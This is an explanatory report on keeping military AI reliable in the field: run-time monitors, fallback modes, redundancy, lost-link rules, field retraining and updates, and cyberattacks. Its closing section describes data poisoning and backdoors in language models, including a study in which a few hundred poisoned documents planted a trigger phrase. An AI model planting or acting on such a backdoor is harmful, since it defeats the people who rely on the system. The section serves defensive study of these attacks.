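Nobody can test a large neural network on every input it might receive, so run-time assurance surrounds the network with simpler software that engineers can check thoroughly. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes each action, and a monitor checks whether the machine could still reach safety after taking it. If not, a simple controller takes over. Engineers have verified in advance that this controller can bring the machine to safety from any state the monitor allows.

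The timing of the switch is the difficult part, because the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Take a robotic supply vehicle driving at 10 metres per second, whose simple controller does nothing but brake:

1. The monitor checks for obstacles every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold. The vehicle covers 10 × 0.3 = 3 metres in that time.
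2. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs a further 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop.
3. The monitor must therefore order braking when an obstacle is 13 metres away, plus a margin for errors in the distance measurement.

On mud, the brakes may produce only half that deceleration, which would increase the stopping distance to 23 metres. A monitor set for dry road would then switch too late, even if its code had no errors. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about brakes, ground and sensors are true.

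*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The airliner's normal flight controller used sophisticated new software, and its backup used the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The older laws fly the aircraft less efficiently, which is acceptable in a backup.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in its F-16 fighters to keep pilots from flying into the ground when they lose consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery immediately, and compares this path with an onboard digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and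 then returns control to the pilot.

It waits until almost the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up, because its designers wanted above all to avoid doing harm or getting in the way of a pilot flying low on purpose. Pilots tend to switch off a system that often interrupts them, and then they lose its protection.

A declassified cockpit recording from 2016 shows how this works. A student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor was calling on him to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. Each save is a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, though there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The count does not include crashes that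 the system failed to prevent, so it can't give a success rate.

Auto GCAS contains no trained model, and the complex controller it overrides is a human pilot. It is good evidence that a simple program can take over safely at high speed without outside help. The evidence applies less well to target recognition, because Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground, and no map shows whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or refugees. A monitor can use the same kind of calculation to stop a drone from leaving a permitted area or attacking after a set time, but not to check whether the drone has the right target.

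### Falling back in planned steps

Complete shutdown is often the wrong response to a fault. Sofia and colleagues describe run-time monitoring as a way to let a system degrade gracefully, losing some functions while others continue. On a decision-support server at a forward post, the steps might be:

1. In normal operation, the server merges all its feeds, marks vehicles on the map and ranks possible responses.
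2. If one processor fails or overheats, a smaller model takes over, covers fewer types of vehicle and updates the map less often.
3. If the monitor finds that images no longer resemble the training data, the server stops ranking responses and shows its labels as unconfirmed.
4. If stored test images with known answers come back wrong, the weights or the hardware may be damaged. The server switches the model off and shows only the raw feeds.
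5. If the server stops altogether, the staff work from radio reports and a paper map.

Each of these fallback modes needs its own test before deployment, and the screen has to show which one is active. Users also need to practice working in each mode. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected as designed, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The crew did not understand what was happening and stalled an aircraft they could have kept flying. All 228 people on board died. A soldier who has relied on the server's ranked list for months may be no better prepared to work from raw video.

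A watchdog timer, a much simpler device, deals with software that hangs. It is a small circuit that restarts the computer if the computer stops sending it a regular signal. It would not have helped the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose computer kept running with an inaccurate clock.

Plans for monitoring often lag behind plans for the weapon. In October 2026, GAO reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, such as target identification or surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, if a team adds monitoring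 late, the device may have no spare memory or computing power for it.

### How reliability changes when nobody can make repairs

Engineers describe how often equipment breaks down by its mean time between failures, or MTBF. The mean time to repair, MTTR, covers everything from the failure until the equipment works again, including the wait for parts. The share of time for which repairable equipment works is its availability:

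availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

A server with a mean time between failures of 5,000 hours that a technician can repair within a day has an availability of 5,000 ÷ 5,024, or 99.5 per cent. If the spare part takes three weeks to reach the front, availability falls to 5,000 ÷ 5,504, or 90.8 per cent, even though the server is no more likely to break. In a remote post, a box of spare disks may therefore improve availability more than a more reliable server would.

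If no repair is possible, availability is the wrong measure, and what counts is the chance of getting through the mission without a failure. For a mission of length T and a constant failure rate, this is:

chance of survival = exp(−T ÷ MTBF)

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets. If a type of server has an MTBF of 5,000 hours, or about seven months, only exp(−1), or 37 per cent, of the units will run that long without failing. The chance that one unit survives a 30-day mission of 720 hours is exp(−0.144), or 86.6 per cent, so about one server in seven will fail during the mission.

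A second unit helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Each has a 13.4 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8 per cent, and at least one survives in 98.2 per cent of missions.

Two servers in the same cellar are not independent. They share a generator and an air supply, and they run the same software. One fault that disables several supposedly independent units at once is a common-cause failure. Suppose that 20 per cent of each unit's failures are of this kind:

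1. The chance that no common-cause failure happens during the mission is exp(−0.2 × 0.144) = 97.2 per cent.
2. The chance that a single unit escapes its own separate failures is exp(−0.8 × 0.144) = 89.1 per cent, so it suffers one with a probability of 10.9 per cent.
3. At least one of the two units escapes with a probability of 1 − 0.109² = 98.8 per cent.
4. The pair survives if both conditions hold, which gives 0.972 × 0.988 = 96.0 per cent.

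The chance of losing both servers has risen from 1.8 to 4.0 per cent. A third server raises the chance that at least one survives to only 97.0 per cent, and adding more cannot raise it above 97.2 per cent, because the shared fault disables them all. At that point a second generator is a better purchase than another server.

| Units | Chance that at least one survives 720 hours, if independent | With 20% common-cause failures |
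|---|---|---|
| One | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Two | 98.2% | 96.0% |
| Three | 99.8% | 97.0% |

These figures exclude enemy action and are calculated as if equipment did not wear out, all units ran from the start and the switch between them always worked. The 20 per cent is an example, and a real installation might have more or less. An artillery shell that hits the cellar is also a common cause, and no amount of spare equipment in the same room can guard against it. Redundancy can also strain the limited resources of small devices, as Sen and Dasgupta point out.

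### Two copies of one model

Running the same model on two processors protects against a processor failure but does almost nothing about wrong answers, because identical weights give practically the same output for the same image. If a model mislabels 10 per cent of images, two models with that error rate and independent errors would both be wrong on 1 per cent. Two copies of the same model would both be wrong on 10 per cent, and their agreement may give the crew false confidence.

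The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 after the same software error shut down both its active navigation unit and the backup. The two units, which measured the rocket's position and motion, were identical and ran software from the slower Ariane 4. Both were in working order, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

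Separately written programs do better, but less than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions failed very rarely, but several failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain, because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

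Neural networks trained on the same images can make the same mistakes, even if their designs differ. A useful backup should therefore differ from the main system in what it measures or how it works, such as a thermal camera or a simple program that tracks a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows. The backup can be worse than the main system as long as it fails on different occasions.

### What a machine may do when its link is lost

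A remotely operated machine can be expected to lose its link at times, so its programmers have to choose in advance how it will respond. The four basic responses each have their own drawbacks.

| Behaviour | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Navigation that still works, and enough fuel or battery | The enemy follows the machine to its crew |
| Loiter and wait for the link | Time, and a place out of enemy fire | A circling aircraft is an easy target |
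| Continue the mission | Onboard guidance, and orders that are still valid | Nobody can call off an attack if civilians arrive |
| Abort by landing, stopping or crashing | A place where this endangers nobody | The machine is lost, and the enemy may recover it |

The right choice depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can usually stop where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't. A reconnaissance drone is worth bringing home, while a strike drone with a live warhead may endanger its own crew when it lands.

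Designers often combine the responses. A reconnaissance drone might hold its course for five seconds in case the interruption is brief, climb to regain a line of sight to its antenna, circle for a few minutes and then fly home. Its battery limits how long it can circle. If it is 12 kilometres away and flies at 20 metres per second, the return takes ten minutes. If it has 16 minutes of battery left and must keep two in reserve, it can circle for at most four minutes.

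The rule for leaving a fallback mode needs as much care as the rule for entering it. Secret's unit trapped Russian drones by switching its jammer on and off, because the drones resumed their mission as soon as the signal came back. A designer can prevent this by requiring a steady link for a minute or more before the drone resumes its mission, or by making the decision to return home final. Some drones will then fly home after a harmless interruption.

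### The American rule on lost communications

For armed machines, the choice between continuing and aborting is also legal and political. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

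The Department of Defense's original directive of 2012 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not choose new targets. It could engage only targets "previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone that lost its link could finish its attack on a tank that its pilot had marked, but it could not choose another target.

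The January 2023 version no longer contains that rule. Its nearest equivalent requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If the link is down, the weapon cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement. But if it can still stay within its limits, losing the link does not by itself require it to stop.

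Part of the old rule survives in the definitions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from a special review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact, which the old text prohibited, has such a mode, so its developers would normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

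The directive exempts some defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, including ones that protect a base from a distance over a network. These weapons may engage equipment, but not people, without the special review. Jamming can prevent the operator from intervening during the attack the weapon is there to stop, and the directive has no separate rule for that case. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, such as an unarmed reconnaissance drone or a language model that drafts reports.

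The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Its glossary adds that reducing the risk of failure does not mean never engaging targets. War on the Rocks favours more autonomy. It notes that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and argues that such weapons are increasingly important for a war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Just Security calls for tighter definitions because people use terms for autonomy interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights. The two positions differ mainly on whether a decision made before launch gives humans enough control when nobody can revise it afterwards.

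The text may already have changed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest in March. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so as of December 2026 the 2023 wording is the latest that can be confirmed.

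### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones already continue their attacks after losing contact, mostly by using target lock. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its video link 500 metres from the target, it has 20 seconds left to fly. In that time, a lorry driving at 36 kilometres per hour moves 200 metres. A drone that holds its course will miss, but one that can track the lorry in its camera image may still hit it.

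The most widely quoted figures come from the 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, which reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. On average, a unit would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. No public flight records are available to check these figures, and developers and military units both have reasons to report success. The comparison may also be skewed if crews save the more expensive guided drones for clear weather and easy targets. Autonomous guidance plausibly raises the hit rate, since many pilots lose their signal just before impact, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

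Ihor Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets seems to contradict those figures, but the two may describe different tasks. Tracking a vehicle that a pilot has already marked is much easier for software than finding a camouflaged one by itself.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described a longer period without contact in its attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025. It had smuggled 117 small drones close to the bases in lorries. According to the SBU, some of them lost their signal, switched to AI guidance along a planned route and detonated on reaching their assigned targets. The SBU did not publish how many drones did this or how often they hit. It claimed hits on 41 aircraft, but analysts using satellite images could confirm far fewer losses.

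Sales figures show demand for the equipment, but not how well it works. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German company, announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. The company says a drone with its kit can follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away despite jamming.

Target lock, as Ukrainian pilots describe it, would have complied even with the 2012 American rule, because a person selects the target before the link is lost. The airfield attack would have too, if the SBU's account is accurate. But if smoke hides the marked vehicle for two seconds and the software switches to a similar one beside it, the drone attacks something that nobody selected. The pilot, who has lost the video, may never find out.

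## Updating and repairing AI in the field

Fallback modes and spare units keep a system working for a while, but a frozen model needs new weights before it can recognise a new kind of launcher. Delivery alone can take too long. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran ten days after its release. Before an AI update can be delivered, someone has to collect and label pictures of the launcher, retrain the model and check that it still recognises everything the old version did.

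### One update from start to finish

Suppose the server at a forward post keeps labelling a new enemy launcher as a lorry. The soldiers know the label is wrong because their drone pilots have watched the launcher fire. The developer has no access to the server, so other people have to do each part of the repair.

The crew starts by collecting examples. The server stores far more video than anyone can send or review, so software has to choose which frames to use. In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Andreas Hellander, who heads the edge-AI company Scaleout, describes programs that select the frames most likely to improve a model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects. Such a program may miss this launcher, because a model can confidently mislabel it as a lorry. The soldiers therefore need a button that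 marks an answer as wrong and saves the image.

Larger systems work in a similar way. Under a contract announced in October 2026, the company Applied Intuition is to equip five American destroyers with software that uses the ships' cameras and infrared sensors to detect and track nearby vessels. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026), the system sends selected clips ashore for retraining.

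Next, a person has to label the images. Hellander says the software reduces the searching but does not replace human judgement. CSIS estimates that a classifier for satellite images needs tens of thousands of labelled examples of each type of object, and a former official told an interviewer that Project Maven had 400 people labelling images in eight-hour shifts. Adding one launcher to a trained model usually takes fewer examples, because the model already responds to wheels, tubes and edges. Even so, a post that photographs the launcher thirty times in a week will probably have too few. Analysts at a rear headquarters can combine its pictures with those from other units.

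Engineers at the rear then retrain the model. They may work for the army, or for the vendor if the army is willing to hand over the images. Some units manage to bring the engineers closer to the front. CSIS describes two Ukrainian volunteers who built a program for finding camouflaged targets, improved it with the soldiers who used it, and had it in service within weeks. Where there is no engineer, a trained operator can run a prepared retraining script but may not be able to tell whether an odd result matters.

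A separate team should test the result in the compressed form that will run on the server. The team needs new images of the launcher, and a fixed collection of older images to check that the model hasn't become worse at recognising other things. Such losses are easy to miss if the collection is small. If a model recognises 90 per cent of ambulances, its score on 100 ambulance pictures can easily fall between 84 and 96 by chance, so the testers could not detect a real loss of two or three points.

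An officer with authority over the system then approves the release, and the signing office signs the update. The signature proves who issued it as long as the signing keys stay secret. Along with the weights, the package should contain matching settings, a list of compatible hardware and software, and a new reference set for the server's run-time monitor. If a monitor that measures distance from the training data keeps using the old set after retraining, it might raise alarms over familiar images.

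A courier brings the update package on a drive, or a radio operator receives it over a radio link. The server checks the signature and version, whether the file is complete, and whether there is enough free storage. The soldier who plugs in the drive should only have to read "accepted" or "rejected", with a reason.

Installation is safest with two storage areas. The old model stays in the first while the server writes the new one to the second, so a power cut halfway through leaves the old model intact. The server then restarts with the new model and tests it on stored images with known answers. If the server crashes or the model's answers are wrong, the server restarts with the old model from the first area, a step called a rollback.

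An automatic rollback restores the old model if the new one will not run, but it may not detect a new model that runs badly. Hellander describes a further check called shadow mode, in which the new model processes live images alongside the old one before an operator approves it. If the server handles 2,000 images a day and the two models disagree on 3 per cent of them, the crew has 60 images a day to review. This review will not find mistakes that both models make. The crew should therefore keep the old version, along with its settings and monitor data, for some weeks after the switch, and the unit should decide beforehand who may order a return to it.

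### What fits through a slow link

Units at the front may have to share a narrow radio or satellite channel. At 256 kilobits per second, which is far slower than home broadband, what they can update depends largely on file size.

A language model with 7 billion weights, or parameters, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, or 28 billion bits, when each weight has 4 bits. Transferring it at 256,000 bits per second takes 109,375 seconds, or about 30 hours. A 40-megabyte file contains 320 million bits and takes 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes. The other times below are calculated the same way.

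| What the unit sends or receives | Size | Time at 256 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Small image detector, 10 million weights at 8 bits | 10 MB | 5 minutes |
| Adapter for a language model | 40 MB | 21 minutes |
| 200 selected images of 2 MB each | 400 MB | 3.5 hours |
| Language model, 7 billion weights at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 30 hours |
| 10,000 unselected images of 2 MB each | 20 GB | 7 days |

These times exclude other traffic, error correction and interruptions. If the link breaks at random once every two hours on average, the chance that it stays up for 30.4 hours is exp(−30.4 ÷ 2), or about one in four million, so a transfer that restarts after every break would practically never finish. The sender can avoid this by splitting the file into one-megabyte pieces, which take 31 seconds each, and resending only the pieces that fail.

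A courier may still be quicker than the radio if the road is safe enough. Copying the 3.5-gigabyte model from a drive that reads 100 megabytes per second takes 35 seconds, so the courier gets it there sooner on any journey shorter than about 30 hours. The unit also avoids sending 30 hours of acknowledgement signals, which could help the enemy locate it.

### Four routes for changing a model

Replacing the whole model is the simplest way to update it, because every unit ends up with exactly the weights that the testers approved. This is usually the best method for a drone's detector, since each transfer takes five minutes and a more complicated method would save little time. Large language models are harder to update this way.

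**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a large model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. In the most common type, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), engineers take a grid of weights W and add to it the product of two much thinner grids:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in W. In a typical model with 7 billion weights, adapters of this thickness on all the main grids have about 20 million weights, which take up about 40 megabytes at two bytes each.

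An adapter can teach a model a new report format or the names of new equipment, but it can't change the model as much as full retraining can. It also fits only the model for which engineers trained it. If a post missed the last model replacement and still runs the older weights, the same adapter may produce poor answers there, so the server has to check the model's version before loading the adapter. The crew can remove a bad adapter by switching it off.

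**Retraining on the device.** A unit can also retrain its model on its own equipment without sending anything out. In Janes' *AI development, training at the tactical edge inches towards reality*, Justin Neroda of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described this as "relatively non-existent" in the military systems of the time, though he expected it to become more common. Hellander now says that small platforms normally only run their models in flight, while staff can retrain and approve models on ground computers.

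Memory explains much of this. A common training method needs 16 bytes for every weight it changes: four for the weight, four for the direction of the change and eight for a record of earlier changes. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 gigabytes for training, not counting the data being processed. Storing the compressed model takes only 3.5 gigabytes. Training only a 20-million-weight adapter needs 0.32 gigabytes, plus the memory to hold the fixed model. A ruggedised server might do that overnight if someone has labelled the examples and the generator has enough fuel.

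**Federated learning.** In federated learning, several units train copies of one model on their own data and share only the changes in the weights. One round works as follows:

1. A central server sends every unit the same starting model.
2. Each unit trains its copy on its own labelled images.
3. Each unit sends back the difference between its new weights and the starting weights.
4. The server averages the differences, giving more influence to units with more examples, and adds the average to the starting model.

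Suppose three posts have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and their training changes one weight by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.03 = +0.017, so the server raises that weight by 0.017. It calculates the change to every other weight the same way.

The images never leave the posts, which helps when they are secret or too large to send. But the radio transfers can take a long time. With a 40-megabyte adapter, each round takes 21 minutes in each direction, so 20 rounds take about 14 hours. If the units trained all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model, a single transfer at 4 bits per weight would take 30 hours.

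The average may also work poorly for every unit, because a post in a forest and a post in a town can need opposite changes to the same weight. A unit that reconnects after three weeks may send changes it made to a version of the model that the others no longer use. Hellander adds that staff still have to secure, validate and audit the shared changes. They have to do this without pictures, because they never receive any.

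| Route | Traffic over the link | Work on site | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 5 minutes for a small detector, 30 hours for a language model | Install and check | Too slow for large models on weak links |
| Adapter | About 21 minutes | Install and check the base version | Limited change; tied to one base model |
| Retraining on the device | None | Label, retrain, test and approve | Few examples and no independent testers |
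| Federated learning | About 42 minutes per round with an adapter | Label and retrain | One average for different conditions |

For most cut-off units, it is sensible to send a few hundred selected images back and receive a tested model or adapter in return. Retraining on site makes sense when the unit cannot send anything for weeks and has someone who can judge the result.

### How local retraining can damage a working model

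A model uses the same weights for many labels instead of storing a separate entry for each object, so a change that improves one answer can spoil another. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then trained it only on adding two, and it quickly lost the sums it had learned first.

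A model with three weights can show the mechanism. It checks an image for tracks, a turret and camouflage netting, and scores each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A total above 0.6 means "military vehicle". The original weights are 0.5 for tracks, 0.5 for a turret and 0 for netting, so the model detects tanks and excludes diggers, but misses lorries under nets.

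For a month, a post has seen only diggers and lorries covered in netting. It retrains the model on pictures of them, with a target score of 0 for diggers and 1 for lorries. Training lowers the weight for tracks to 0 and raises the weight for netting to 1. The weight for a turret stays at 0.5 because no vehicle in the new pictures has one.

| Vehicle | Original score | After training on local pictures only | After training on local pictures and old tank pictures |
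|---|---|---|---|
| Tank without netting | 1.0, found | 0.5, missed | 1.0, found |
| Digger | 0.5, ignored | 0, ignored | 0, ignored |
| Lorry under a net | 0, missed | 1.0, found | 1.0, found |

The retrained model makes no mistakes on the post's own pictures, so the crew would see an improvement and learn of the damage only when a tank arrived. Adding old tank pictures to the training solves the problem here, because the weight for a turret then rises to 1. Real networks have millions of weights and lack such readable features, but it also helps there to keep some old examples for training and others for testing, and to reject any version that scores below a set threshold on the test examples. An adapter leaves the original weights intact, so the crew can always return to the original model, although the model can still do worse on old tasks while the adapter is running.

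Bad labels can also make a model worse. If a tired crew accepts the model's answers as correct and trains on them, the retraining reinforces the model's existing mistakes. If ten posts retrain separately, the army soon has ten different models, and a fix tested on one may not work on the others. Hellander warns that uncontrolled retraining during a mission creates "serious assurance problems", meaning that nobody can show that the system in use is still the one that passed its tests.

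### Project AMMO

The best-documented attempt to shorten the whole process is the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines. The navy began it in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. According to Verdict (2024), five companies each supplied part of a system for tracking, changing and redeploying the models.

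Mine-hunting models need frequent changes because the background varies so much. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that identifying objects on sand is different from identifying them on rock or among debris. According to the DIU's director, Doug Beck, crews used to remove the Lionfish drone's software and mail it to engineers, who returned it about six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Now the navy can send a new model by radio when the drone surfaces, though not during a dive, because ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater.

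The claimed saving is large, but the figures vary with the source:

- Beck said that the process had shrunk from six months to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australian forces.
- Ksiazek gave less than one week, down from six months.
- The DIU and the navy claimed a 97 per cent cut at an exercise in the autumn of 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Six days instead of 183 is a cut of 97 per cent, so this agrees with Beck's best result.
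- The software company Domino Data Lab, one of the five suppliers, claims two separate reductions in Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026): retraining from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the drones from six months to six days.

Beck's range of one to two weeks is the safest estimate for ordinary use. All of these people had an interest in the project's success, and Domino's account doesn't make clear whether a complete update takes six days or twelve. A cut from months to weeks is still easy to believe, because much of the old delay had little to do with AI. Domino says software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance, and the project separated the two.

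These claims about speed also don't show how accurate the quickly retrained models are, because they come without any count of the mines the models found or missed. The results for complete missions are somewhat more informative. Alex Campbell of the DIU told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the sea floor for mines, and that missions took two fewer days and needed ten fewer sailors. Sailors still review the images before the navy clears a shipping lane.

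The navy has continued to pay for the work. In 2025 it awarded Domino $16.5 million, a deal that Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes as widening the project beyond mines. In April 2026, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the navy gave the company a contract for up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) quotes Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". He was describing what the navy could do, and a navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

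AMMO does not show that a ship can retrain a model on its own, because the engineers work in the cloud. Domino hosts its platform in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for American government customers. A navy that lost its connection to that cloud could keep using its current models but would need another way to improve them.

### New models within 30 days

American policy now sets a deadline for making new large commercial models deployable. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that directs its chief AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release". The strategy makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Its stated reason is that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old.

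The deadline departs sharply from earlier practice. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) points out that Microsoft needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its air-gapped cloud for top-secret work. The new rule covers models that vendors release to the public, so it does not directly set a schedule for a mine detector that the navy retrains for itself.

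Testing has to share the 30 days with security checks, the transfer to closed networks, installation and connection to other software. If those take 20 days, ten are left for testing. That is enough to run automated tests that staff prepared in advance, but detecting rare errors requires many cases. Suppose that a model invents a unit's position in one of every 1,000 reports. The chance of seeing no such error in 3,000 test reports is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or 5 per cent, so testers need about that many clean reports to be reasonably sure that the error is rarer. At ten minutes per report, checking them takes 500 hours, or about ten working days for six people. This covers only one kind of error in one kind of task, and testers have to repeat it for the next release.

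The strategy sets no minimum period for testing. It calls for removing "blockers", a list that includes permission to operate software, testing and certification, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That wording suggests that its drafters saw testing itself, not just slow testing, as an obstacle. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

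Waiting to update leaves a unit with faults that the vendor may already have corrected. But a new model that is better on average can still be worse at a job the unit has built around the old one. A vendor could give government testers more time by sending them a copy before the public release, when the 30 days start. A department that can install a model within 30 days must also be able to remove it as quickly, which means keeping the earlier model available on every network. Whether each unit should take every update or stay on a version it trusts is a separate decision.

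### What people on site can repair

A soldier or ship's technician can fix many faults without a new model by restarting a computer, replacing a disk, cleaning a lens or reloading software, if the system helps to locate the fault and the contract permits the repair. The most useful aids are a built-in test program, spare parts and a known-good copy, which is a complete copy of the software, settings and weights tested on the same type of hardware. The copy should be on a write-protected drive so that a fault or an intruder cannot alter it along with the original.

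When a server starts to mislabel vehicles, a technician without AI training can narrow down the cause:

1. Check the power, temperature, disks and memory with the built-in test, and replace any part that fails.
2. Run the stored test images. If the answers are wrong, compare the weights with the known-good copy. If they differ, reload them.
3. If the weights match but the answers are still wrong, suspect the processor or the surrounding software. Reload all the software, then swap the processor unit.
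4. If the test images come out right but live images do not, examine the camera. Look for dirt, a loose cable or a wrong setting, and try a spare.
5. If a good camera makes no difference, the vehicles or surroundings have probably changed. Switch to a fallback mode, save examples and request a new model.

Spare parts can introduce new faults. Suppose a technician fits a camera with a wider lens, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels instead of 2,000, and does not update the settings. A tank 7 metres long, seen from the side at 1,000 metres, now covers 7 pixels. The software, still using the old focal length, calculates the tank's length as 7 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 3.5 metres, and a check on physical size might reject it as too small. Designers can prevent this by having each camera report its type and by blocking the size check until somebody has entered the right values.

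Reloading a known-good copy also brings back any flaw that engineers fixed after they made the copy, so the crew has to reinstall later updates. If the weights changed without an authorised update, the crew should save the altered copy before overwriting it, because a specialist may need it to determine whether a failing disk or an intruder caused the change.

The people on site usually cannot repair a circuit board, find a fault in the vendor's code or explain why an undamaged model confuses two vehicles. A specialist can often help remotely if the crew sends the version number, the test results and a few dozen failed images, which take up far less of a weak link than a full recording. The system should also not need the vendor's permission to start. Hellander says that Scaleout's platform does not contact the company to check a licence, so it can keep working and a crew can restart it without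 a connection.

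## Cyberattacks on AI systems in the field

An enemy can deliberately cause faults that a technician would usually assume were accidental and try to fix by reloading software or swapping a camera. This often doesn't require touching the model. Someone who takes over the computer running the model can delete its weights, feed it false images or change the labels on the commander's screen. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, puts this kind of conventional intrusion first among the risks and warns that it may do more damage than attacks designed for AI.

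AI gives an attacker some new ways in. Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer, runs a programme of simulated attacks at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on the problem has been "overly focused on the model". Between the developer's office and the front, an attacker can get in through the training data and suppliers, the update channel, the network, the sensors, or a captured device.

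### Training data and suppliers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model misbehaves. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the model receives an input chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The attacker doesn't need access to any military network, because developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and image models often start from public datasets and open-source software. An insider at a supplier could poison the data with less effort.

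Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

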